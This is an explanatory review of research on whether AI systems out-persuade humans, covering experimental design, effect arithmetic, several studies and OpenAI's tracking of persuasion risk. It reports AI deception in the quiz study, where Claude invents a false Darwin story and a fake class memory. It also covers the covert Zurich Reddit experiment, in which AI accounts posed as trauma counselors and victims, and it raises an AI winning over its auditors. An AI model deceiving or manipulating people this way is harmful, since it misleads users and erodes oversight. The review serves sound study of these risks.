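# Is AI more persuasive than people? How far the evidence holds across tasks, audiences and human competitors

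## What the claim says and how persuasion is measured

Research on AI persuasion examines whether systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can change what people believe or do by talking with them, and whether they do so better than people can. Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. Volunteers state a view, spend about ten minutes chatting by text with an AI or a human who argues for a set position, and then state their view again. The person or AI system doing the arguing is called the persuader, and the volunteer is the target ("persuadee" in some papers).

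The best-known version of the claim began as a forecast. On October 25, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. Fox News reported the remark the following week in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reproduces it alongside an October 2026 post by Elon Musk, who predicted that many people, perhaps including himself, would be "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", meaning won over in a single exchange.

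By the time Musk wrote, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The technology site Techdirt covered the finding in July under the headline *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), which omits the paper's qualifier "in text-based dialogue".

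Those words matter partly because of elections. A campaign with software that argues better than its staff could replace them and hold far more conversations. Fraud gangs, which now need people to deceive victims one at a time, could do the same. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise a less familiar worry, that an AI system with its own aims might win over the people whose job is to audit it.

### Five blanks to fill in

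To test the claim that "AI is more persuasive than humans", researchers first have to specify the task (what the persuader is trying to achieve), the audience (who the targets are and whether they agreed to the conversation) and the human baseline (who the AI is compared with, and their training, pay, tools and time). They also have to specify the medium, the time limit, the outcome, such as a stated opinion, a donation or a vote, and when that outcome is recorded.

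Whether AI or people are more persuasive can depend on how the comparison is specified. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with professional fundraisers. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a lender that used both AI and human callers to chase late payments. In both studies, the persuaders were asking for money.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
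|---|---|---|
| Task | Get the target to give to Save the Children | Get the target to pay an overdue bill |
| Audience | Paid online participants who had agreed to a chat | Customers of a Chinese online lender who had missed a payment |
| Human baseline | 18 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, on £140 an hour | Working debt collectors, paid partly by results |
| Medium and time | One text chat, typically ten minutes | Phone calls over several days |
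| Outcome | Share of a £1 bonus donated straight afterwards | Value repaid by the fifth day, as a share of the overdue amount |
| Result | AI ahead by 14.7 percentage points | AI behind by 12 percentage points |

These two comparisons can't show which blank in the claim made the difference, because nearly all of them changed at once, and so did the AI. The fundraising system was Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model from 2026. The AI debt callers followed scripts and spoke in a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognize as a machine's, and the data run from 2021 to 2023. A claim about AI persuasion should give the model's name and date, as well as the job of the humans it is compared with.

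### What counts as persuasion

People also disagree about what "persuasion" should cover, and that alone can lead them to opposite conclusions from the same data. Tadepalli reads the expert experiments as showing that the best models are superhuman "on paper". Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts those experiments but still places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional. This is partly because Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to be achieving in the world. Linch also judges AI on a much wider set of abilities, including mass persuasion, capturing attention, building relationships and founding new ideologies.

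*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion in a more usual way, as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the target could, at least in theory, resist. The possibility of resistance separates it from coercion, such as a threat of violence. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the target's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

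Some writers distinguish more sharply between persuasion and manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. This definition is closer to everyday usage, but it is hard to apply to an actual conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. If the client then joins a gym, it is hard to tell whether the evidence or the shaming led to the decision.

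A rating scale measures how far people shifted, but not why. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. In one condition, they told the model to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. They called their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because both honest and manipulative techniques could have contributed to it. They counted the manipulative techniques separately, and the count did not reliably predict how far people shifted.

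The experiments measure persuasion in the broad sense, which includes manipulation. When an AI wins one, it has influenced people more than its human competitors did, but this doesn't show that it had better arguments. The expert study gives some reason for this distinction, because inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones were.

### How an experiment isolates the effect

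Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments show the standard design. The target first answers three questions about a position on UK policy, which are averaged into an agreement score from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns the target to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation. The persuader argues for the position in a text chat of two to ten turns, with a median length of 14 minutes, and the target doesn't learn whether the partner is a person or a machine. After the chat, the target answers the same three questions.

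Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything that might affect the result, such as age, politics, stubbornness and prior knowledge. If one group then scores higher than another by more than chance would produce, the conversations are the likely cause.

People's answers change even when nobody tries to persuade them, because they think again or read the question more carefully the second time. Researchers subtract the control group's change to remove this effect. Hackenburg and colleagues used an active control, meaning that the control group also chatted with an AI (ChatGPT-4o), but about a neutral topic. The main difference between the groups was therefore the attempt to persuade.

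Other researchers use different control groups, which changes what the result means. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group had no conversation. Instead, participants turned over information cards that the researchers had picked to favor one side, just as they had told the model to do. Subtracting that group's change leaves only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Although both teams use a scale from 0 to 100, comparing their results doesn't show which AI was more persuasive.

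When the outcome is an action, such as a donation, researchers may have no earlier measurement. They can still compare randomly assigned groups, because the groups would have given about the same amount on average if nobody had asked them to donate.

### The arithmetic of persuasive effects

In a hypothetical experiment, 300 people rate a proposal to ban cars from a city center and are randomly assigned to three groups of 100.

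| Group | Average before | Average after | Change | Effect over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control chat | 40 | 41 | +1 | n/a |
| Human persuader | 40 | 48 | +8 | 7 |
| AI persuader | 40 | 53 | +13 | 12 |

The persuasive effect is a group's average change minus the control group's average change. In this experiment, it is 12 points for the AI and 7 for the humans. The AI's lead is the difference between those two effects, 5 points. "AI moves opinion by 12 points" and "AI beats humans by 5 points" are both correct, but it is easy to quote the first when the argument is about whether AI is more persuasive than people. An AI can have a large effect relative to the control group and still have no lead if the humans do just as well.

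The two quantities also respond differently to the choice of control. Write *A*, *H* and *C* for the average changes in the AI, human and control groups. The lead is then

(*A* − *C*) − (*H* − *C*) = *A* − *H*

and the control group drops out. Now replace the neutral chat with one-sided reading that moves the control group by 6 points instead of 1. The AI's effect falls from 12 to 7 and the humans' effect from 7 to 2, while the lead stays at 5.

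Ratios do depend on the control group. In the first version of the example the AI is 1.7 times as persuasive as the humans (12 divided by 7), and in the second it is 3.5 times as persuasive (7 divided by 2), though the persuaders did nothing differently. Hackenburg and colleagues describe their AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations, based on dividing an effect of 21.3 percentage points by one of 6.6. The 6.6 is an imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values that fit the data once chance is allowed for) from 1.5 to 11.6, partly because the control group had only 341 people. The AI's lead of 14.7 points doesn't depend on the control group, and its interval is narrower, from 11.3 to 18.1, so "about 15 points more" is a more reliable way to state the result.

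Published estimates usually come from a regression rather than simple subtraction. The regression in the policy experiments adjusts for each target's starting view and the issue discussed. It also accounts for differences between individual persuaders, which is important when 19 canvassers hold 975 conversations, about 51 each. Without that adjustment, the results of a couple of unusually skilled canvassers could be mistaken for evidence about canvassers in general.

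All of these figures are averages. An effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12, or that one person in five moved by 60 and the rest didn't move. The average also doesn't show how many people changed sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 32 still opposes the proposal. Simon compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly against beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

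### Which humans?

If the AI's lead is *A* − *H*, a researcher can change it by recruiting different people, without changing the AI. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the possible human baselines are the average person (in practice usually an online worker paid by the hour), the selected amateur who has outperformed other amateurs at the same task, the working professional, and the best in the world.

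Hackenburg and colleagues tested people from each of these groups, and the AI's lead shrank from 8.2 points over randomly chosen people to 4.6 over elite debaters. With a weaker AI, the choice of comparison group would have determined whether the AI or the humans were more persuasive. The randomly chosen people had an effect of 4.7 points and every other group had an effect of at least 6.9, so an AI with an effect of 6 would have been "more persuasive than humans" when compared with the first group and less persuasive than all the others.

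The rungs are ordered by credentials, which may not match measured results. The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, but in these text chats they did no better than amateurs who had come through the online tournament (6.9 points against 7.2). Door-to-door skill may not carry over to text. "Best in the world" also depends on the task. The debaters included four world champions, but debaters train to win arguments under competition rules. Linch has other people in mind as the most persuasive humans, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face conversation.

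"Superhuman persuasion" should mean doing better than the best humans at a stated task, but the threshold varies. OpenAI has set it at the 95th percentile of arguments from a Reddit forum, which 5% of those human arguments meet by definition.

Stronger human competitors usually differ from weaker ones in more than talent. The randomly chosen people in the expert study had no notice of the topics and no practice. The elite debaters had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and some practice conversations, and they earned more the more persuasive they were. Some of the difference in persuasiveness between the two groups may therefore come from preparation and pay, which is one reason a fair comparison has to specify the conditions as well as the people.

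## Tests against paid online workers: debates and a quiz

Several of the best-known early experiments recruited their human persuaders from the weakest of these groups, people who take part in short paid studies on sites such as Prolific.

In April 2024, Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the first of these tests, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. It used written arguments, with no conversation. Online participants wrote arguments of about 250 words on subjects such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration, knowing that the most persuasive author would earn a bonus. Claude models wrote arguments of the same length. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. The human arguments increased support the most on average, but their lead over Claude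 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was small enough to be due to chance. Claude was given four different prompts, and its most persuasive arguments came from the one that allowed it to invent facts.

A single message gives neither side a chance to answer an objection, so researchers moved on to live exchanges.

### GPT-4 in a timed debate

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 text debates with 900 people in the United States. Half were between two people, and half were between a person and OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair debated one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms.

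Participants first rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. The software then assigned them a side at random. They had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent and three to conclude. They then rated the proposition again, and the researchers measured how far each person had moved toward the opponent's side. When two people debated, each was therefore trying to persuade someone who was arguing the opposite side.

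In half of the debates, one side also received a short profile of the other's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had the profile, it was told to use it to choose more convincing arguments. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no profile.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of higher agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
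|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

An 81.2% increase in odds sounds like a much bigger change than it is. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose half of the people who debate a human finish above 3 on the scale, where higher numbers mean more agreement with the opponent. Their odds are 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% makes them 1.81 to 1, so about 64% finish above 3. If only 20% had finished above 3 against a human, the same increase would raise the figure to 31%.

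Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a 64.4% chance that GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive than a human, leaving out ties. Roughly, if two people start with the same view and finish with different ratings, the one who debated GPT-4 will finish closer to their opponent's side than the one who debated a human about 64% of the time. If the opponents were equally persuasive, this would be 50%. The figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed 64% of people's minds. A simpler analysis, which the researchers consider less suitable for a five-point scale, puts GPT-4's lead at 0.36 points, equivalent to about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

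In every condition except GPT-4 with a profile, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue and away from their opponent's. Defending a position in writing for ten minutes may have helped to convince them of it. GPT-4 could therefore beat the human opponents without moving people very far. The experiment also had no control group that chatted about something unrelated, so it gives a better estimate of GPT-4's lead than of how persuasive either side was.

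GPT-4 led even though it wrote less than the humans, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. About three in four people who debated it realized that it was an AI, but most of the lead remained after adjusting for what people believed about their opponent (+70.2%). GPT-4 with a profile also came out ahead when the researchers kept only the debates in which the opponent argued for their own view, so the lead doesn't seem to come from making people defend views they don't hold. However, that sample was small and the interval was very wide.

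### Did the personal data help?

The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the profile than without it, with a P value of 0.04. A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were involved, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected a calculation error, which raised the value to 0.07. The profile raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%.

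The only clear result is that GPT-4 with a profile beat humans without one. It is uncertain whether GPT-4 without a profile also beat them, because the interval in the table includes both a tie and a lead nearly as large as the headline figure. The profile may have made the difference, or GPT-4 may have been more persuasive than humans even without one, in an experiment too small to detect it.

The corrected article still says that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. To show this, the researchers would need to compare how much GPT-4 and humans each gained from having that information, and neither gain is clearly different from zero.

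The results by topic are uncertain for a similar reason. For the ten propositions on which people held the strongest opinions, GPT-4 with a profile no longer had a statistically significant lead. But its estimated lead was still +64.2%, and that estimate used only a third of the debates, so this is weak evidence that strong opinions protect people from persuasion.

### Claude in a quiz with prizes

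Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used questions that have correct answers, unlike debates about school uniforms. This let them measure whether persuasion left people better or worse informed.

An online quiz on February 10, 2025 involved 1,242 people in the United States. Of these, 354 took the quiz while chatting with a human persuader, 354 while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 alone. The other 354 were the human persuaders.

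Each quiz had ten two-choice questions. Some were ordinary trivia. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. The persuader saw the correct answer, or the recent trend for a forecast, and a private instruction to push the target toward the right or wrong answer. Targets knew that the advice might be unhelpful, but not on which questions. They had up to three minutes per question.

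The human persuaders in this study had a financial incentive to do well. Everyone received £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most persuasive persuaders earned another £10 each, as did the 50 most accurate quiz takers in the two groups that had a persuader.

One quiz question was whether Charles Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*. He did, but the persuaders had to get their targets to say no. A human persuader claimed that the ship was the "terrier", after the boat builder's favorite breed of dog. Claude said that it was HMS *Endeavour*, that people confused the two because Darwin had written about beagles, and that it remembered this from a history of science class. Both stories are false, but Claude's is easier to believe. Claude had been instructed that the quiz was a role-play its partner had consented to, and that lying was fine.

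The researchers counted how often targets chose the answer that the persuader wanted, which they called compliance, and how often targets were right.

| | With Claude | With a human | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | n/a |
| Compliance when pushed toward the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | n/a |
| Compliance when pushed toward the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | n/a |
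| Accuracy when pushed toward the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy when pushed toward the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans, both when giving truthful advice and when deceiving. The compliance figures are high partly because many targets would have picked the right answer anyway, so the change in accuracy better measures the persuaders' effect. Compared with taking the quiz alone, Claude's truthful advice raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and its deceptive advice lowered it by 15.1. Truthful advice from humans raised accuracy by 7.8 points, and their deceptive advice lowered it by the same amount.

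Claude's lead in compliance was about three times as large for deception (10.3 points) as for truthful advice (3.5 points). This gap is not clear evidence that AI is especially good at lying, because the quiz left more room for deception to work. People who get 70% of the questions right unaided can improve by at most 30 points but can fall by 70. When Schoenegger and colleagues removed the questions that nearly everyone could answer unaided, Claude's lead for truthful advice was small enough to be due to chance, while its lead for deception stayed at almost 10 points.

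The effect on earnings came through accuracy, since each wrong answer made a £10 prize less likely. But targets received both honest and deceptive advice during the same quiz. If the two were equally common, overall accuracy would have been about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human, compared with 70% for people working alone. The harm from deception would have almost canceled out the benefit from honest advice. That wouldn't happen with a persuader that deceived people on every question.

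### A lead that shrank, and a second model

Claude's advantage was largest on the first question, when its compliance rate was about 13 points above the humans'. Its rate then fell by about one point with each further question while the humans' stayed level, so its lead would have been around 4 points by the tenth.

The decline came from the deceptive questions. Targets kept following Claude's truthful advice but became less willing to accept its false answers, especially if they had already resisted one. Most likely, they caught Claude confidently asserting something they knew was wrong and trusted it less afterwards. They may also have tired of Claude's repetitive phrasing.

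General suspicion of machines seems less likely to be the cause. About 91% of Claude's targets identified it as an AI, but 51% of the people talking to a human also thought they were talking to an AI, and they were no less compliant than those who correctly identified their partner as human. This comparison was small, though, and the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

They then tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, on 374 new quiz takers, with another 185 taking the quiz alone. Questions about conspiracy theories and personal finance replaced the forecasts. DeepSeek was more persuasive than humans when it was deceptive, but not when it was truthful. On the trivia and invented-answer questions that both quizzes shared, overall compliance was 67.2% for Claude, 62.6% for DeepSeek and 59.3% for humans. DeepSeek's lead over the human persuaders was therefore about 3 points, compared with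 Claude's lead of about 8 over the same people.

This second comparison is weaker than the first because the researchers recruited no new human persuaders. They compared DeepSeek with the humans from the earlier quiz, so random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups of targets were alike. Still, the result made a general claim about AI look premature. The paper first appeared as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, but its current title begins with "When".

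### Seven studies and an average of zero

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, including the debates and the first quiz. Together, the studies had 17,422 participants and included 12 comparisons.

To compare results measured on different scales, the researchers divided the gap between AI and humans in each comparison by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. The result, called Hedges' *g*, averaged 0.02 in favor of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, this would put AI half a point ahead, with a plausible range from about one point behind to two points ahead.

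The researchers estimated that about 76% of the variation in the comparisons' results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. An average of zero can therefore include some experiments that AI won and others that it lost.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether three features explained these differences: the AI model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. None was statistically significant by itself, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In this combined analysis, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics. GPT-4 did better than Claude, but GPT-3 did better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe because GPT-3 is a much weaker model.

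The mix of studies shows why the combined analysis is fragile.

| Format | AI model | Topic | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | GPT-4 | Politics | 2 |
| Conversation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Politics | 2 |
| Conversation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Quiz | 1 |
| Single message | GPT-4 | Health | 2 |
| Single message | GPT-3 | Health | 2 |
| Single message | GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | Politics | 2 |
| Single message | GPT-3 | Propaganda | 1 |

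Nobody had tested a conversation about health or a conversation with GPT-3, and no AI model appears in both formats on the same topic. The analysis can separate the three features only by assuming that their effects add up. It also estimates six numbers from only 12 results, so a good fit may mean very little. Hölbling and colleagues similarly warn about overfitting, where a statistical model matches its own data but wouldn't predict the next study.

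The published estimates imply that Claude should do slightly worse than humans in a quiz conversation, by 0.07 standard deviations. But in the only such experiment in the set, by Schoenegger and colleagues, Claude did better than humans by 7.6 points, or about 0.38 standard deviations. A model that explains 82% of the variation across 12 results shouldn't be that far off on one of them. The quiz result may have been entered into the dataset incorrectly, in which case the true average could be somewhat higher than 0.02. The data are public, so anyone can check this.

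The average has two other limits. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model in the set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is far behind those of late 2026. The researchers also didn't record how skilled or well paid the human persuaders were, and differences between those people may explain some of the disagreement between studies. One study, for example, compared GPT-3 with existing propaganda, which is a different test from asking an online worker to write an argument.

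### What a small bonus buys

The "incentivized" human persuaders in the quiz had little money at stake. Their prize fund was £500, or £1.41 per person on average, and only one in seven could win anything. Those who thought they were about average at persuading had little to gain from extra effort. The debaters in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues received a flat €2.50 for taking part.

Judging by the chat logs, many of the human persuaders in the quiz seem not to have tried very hard. After cleaning, the logs contain 9,027 messages from Claude, averaging 29 words, and 3,538 from the humans, averaging 13. The humans sent about ten messages each, or one per question, although the rules set a minimum of two. Cleaning may have removed some messages, but Claude still wrote more than five times as much text in total. Writing more and sounding more confident are both possible reasons for Claude's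 lead, and a person paid to care about the result could have done more of either.

Even a large bonus wouldn't have given the persuaders in these two experiments skill or preparation. Neither experiment chose them for being persuasive. The debaters learned their topic and side just before they started writing, and each could take part only once, so none improved with practice. Motivated experts have usually been selected for their results, have had the same conversation many times, and will damage their careers if they do it badly.

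Online workers are a reasonable stand-in for the strangers someone might argue with in a comment thread. These experiments are therefore good evidence that some chatbots could out-argue an ordinary internet user by 2025, at least in short exchanges. They are much weaker evidence about whether a campaign should replace its trained staff with chatbots.

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI beat randomly chosen people by 8.2 points. These people were also Prolific workers, paid £12 an hour with a £10 bonus for the top 10%. The AI beat the amateurs who had come through the persuasion tournament by 5.6 points. Those amateurs also came from Prolific, but they had held about 13 practice conversations and earned £24 an hour plus bonuses of about £8 per conversation.

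## Reddit's ChangeMyView as a yardstick

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about four million members, argue without being paid or asked to by a study, unlike the participants in those experiments. A user posts an opinion with reasons and must answer challengers within three hours. Every direct reply to the post must dispute at least part of the opinion. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta" (∆). The forum displays each member's deltas beside their username, and members consider them an honor.

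Researchers like the forum because it records real attempts at persuasion and their results. *I understand your perspective* (2026) uses a well-known collection of 20,626 posts and about 1.26 million comments, or 61 per post. The paper notes that people wrote all of this text before 2016, so none of it can have come from a language model.

A delta is a crude measure of persuasion. It is all or nothing, and the poster alone decides whether to give it, so deltas almost certainly miss smaller changes of view, as *Change My View?* (2026) points out. A poster can also give a delta without switching sides. One user who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects gave a delta to a commenter just for raising factors the user had ignored.

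The forum's commenters are an unusual human baseline. They choose their topics and enjoy arguing, and some have years of practice, so they should be more persuasive than a random online worker. But nobody pays them to try hard, and a careless one-line reply counts as much towards the baseline as a careful essay.

The audience is even more unusual, because posters have asked strangers to challenge them. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told The Washington Post (2025) that he joined after leaving most other social media because it was toxic, and found that the forum allowed any view and enforced civility. Arguments that persuade these posters might not persuade people who haven't asked to be challenged.

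### OpenAI's percentile

OpenAI used the forum to test how persuasively its models write, and describes the method in its *o1 System Card*, a safety report from September 2024. The company collected posts, such as one arguing that guests should take off their shoes by default, along with people's replies. It then had a model write its own replies to the posts. Human raters saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings.

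It reported the result as a percentile, which it defined as the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human reply. At the 80th percentile, the AI reply scores higher four times out of five.

OpenAI repeated the test for the December 2024 edition of its *o1 System Card*, and again in early 2025 for its *o3-mini System Card* and *Deep research System Card*. Deep research is a tool that searches the web and writes long reports.

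| System card | Model | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 50.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 69.5 |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 78.1 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 81.8 |
| December 2024 | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview, o1 | about 80 to 90 |
| January 2025 | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini | 80 to 90 |
| February 2025 | Deep research | 80 to 90 |

GPT-3.5 was as persuasive as the human commenters, and GPT-4o was much more persuasive. Later progress is hard to judge because the later system cards give only a range. The test also seems to have changed. o1-mini's score rose by at least ten points between September and December, yet the December card mentions updated versions only of GPT-4o and o1-preview. A different set of raters or human replies could have caused the rise, so small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is more persuasive than another.

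None of these models passed the 95th percentile, OpenAI's threshold for "clear superhuman performance". The threshold is low in one way, because a model only has to beat typical replies, not the best ones. The September card also concludes that the models "do not outperform top human writers", but none of the tests it describes includes a group of top writers.

In another way, the bar may be too high, because a five-point scale produces many ties. Suppose raters gave the top score of 5 to every AI reply and to 12% of the human replies. If a tie counts as half a win, the AI would reach only the 94th percentile. OpenAI doesn't explain in the cards how it counted ties.

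OpenAI also doesn't make clear how strong the human replies were. It calls them "existing persuasive human responses", which could mean replies that earned a delta or any replies that tried to persuade. Beating four out of five delta winners would be a much greater achievement. The broader meaning seems more likely, because the narrower one would imply that GPT-3.5 matched the forum's most successful arguments.

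### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's list of tracked risks

These tests were part of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the framework's first version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The top risk level for persuasion, "critical", described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI rated o1 and o3-mini "medium".

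In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering this approach. It explained that real-world persuasion also depends on how a campaign personalizes and distributes its content, and that the influence operations it had detected often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. Rating a single written reply doesn't measure these factors.

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would instead rely on rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing.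 In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society as a whole, but argued that OpenAI must still do its share.

Persuasion is still not among the tracked categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European rules, does include "harmful manipulation". But OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The percentiles in the table come from models far behind those of late 2026.

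### The University of Zurich's covert experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI replies on ChangeMyView itself, without telling its users. They described the experiment in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

Their software first removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of AI persuader. The generic kind received only the post. The personalized kind also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third was a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.

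For each post, the software produced 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The team then posted the reply from one of its accounts, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

The AI accounts wrote 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The draft's analysis covers only 478 of an initial 1,061 posts because it excludes those that later disappeared from the forum.

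| Persuader | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among active users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | n/a | n/a |

"Active users" had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. "Experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. Someone with exactly 30 comments would have needed six deltas from those comments to beat the personalized or generic AI.

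Personal data again made no clear difference, since the gap between 18.0% and 16.8% could easily be due to chance. Training a model to imitate successful human comments seems to have made it less persuasive than a model that was only asked for a good reply.

The missing posts are a weakness, because people who found the discussion annoying or unhelpful may have been more likely to delete theirs. But the missing posts probably don't explain the AI's whole lead. If the three AI groups were about the same size, they earned roughly 70 deltas on the 478 surviving posts. Even if none of the other 583 posts had produced a delta, the AI's rate would have been nearly 7%, more than twice the human rate.

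Some of the AI accounts used invented identities. Linch's examples include a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and called it unauthorized. "We think this was wrong," they wrote in a statement quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university stood by that approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer then said the company was considering legal action. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study (*Reddit Issuing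 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

### Why the 78th and 98th percentiles may not conflict

Linch compares GPT-4o's 78th percentile in OpenAI's test with the 98th percentile in the Zurich experiment, and takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests don't bring out models' full persuasive ability. But the two numbers measure such different things that the gap may have little to do with ability.

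OpenAI's raters were third parties who judged how persuasive a reply seemed and didn't report whether it had changed their own minds. In the Zurich study, the person who held the opinion was the judge and could award a delta after several rounds of discussion.

The percentiles also rank different things. OpenAI compared single replies with each other, while the Zurich team compared the AI's average success rate with those of individual users. Most users' rates are bunched near zero, so a persuader moderately better than the typical commenter can outrank almost everyone.

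A rough calculation shows how both results could be true. Suppose the quality of human replies follows a bell curve, the quality of AI replies follows the same curve with a higher average, and posters give a delta to any reply above a fixed quality.

- Humans earn a delta 2.7% of the time, so the required level is 1.93 standard deviations above the average human reply.
- An AI reply beats a human one 78.1% of the time if the AI's average is 1.10 standard deviations above the human average.
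- The AI's average is then only 0.83 standard deviations below the required level, and about 20% of its replies earn a delta.

The generic AI in Zurich earned deltas 16.8% of the time, with an interval from 12% to 23%. The match must be partly luck, because the Zurich team used several models and posted only the best of 16 drafts. But an AI at the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test could plausibly earn deltas six times as often as people do, without having any ability that the test didn't measure.

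### How fair was the contest with human commenters?

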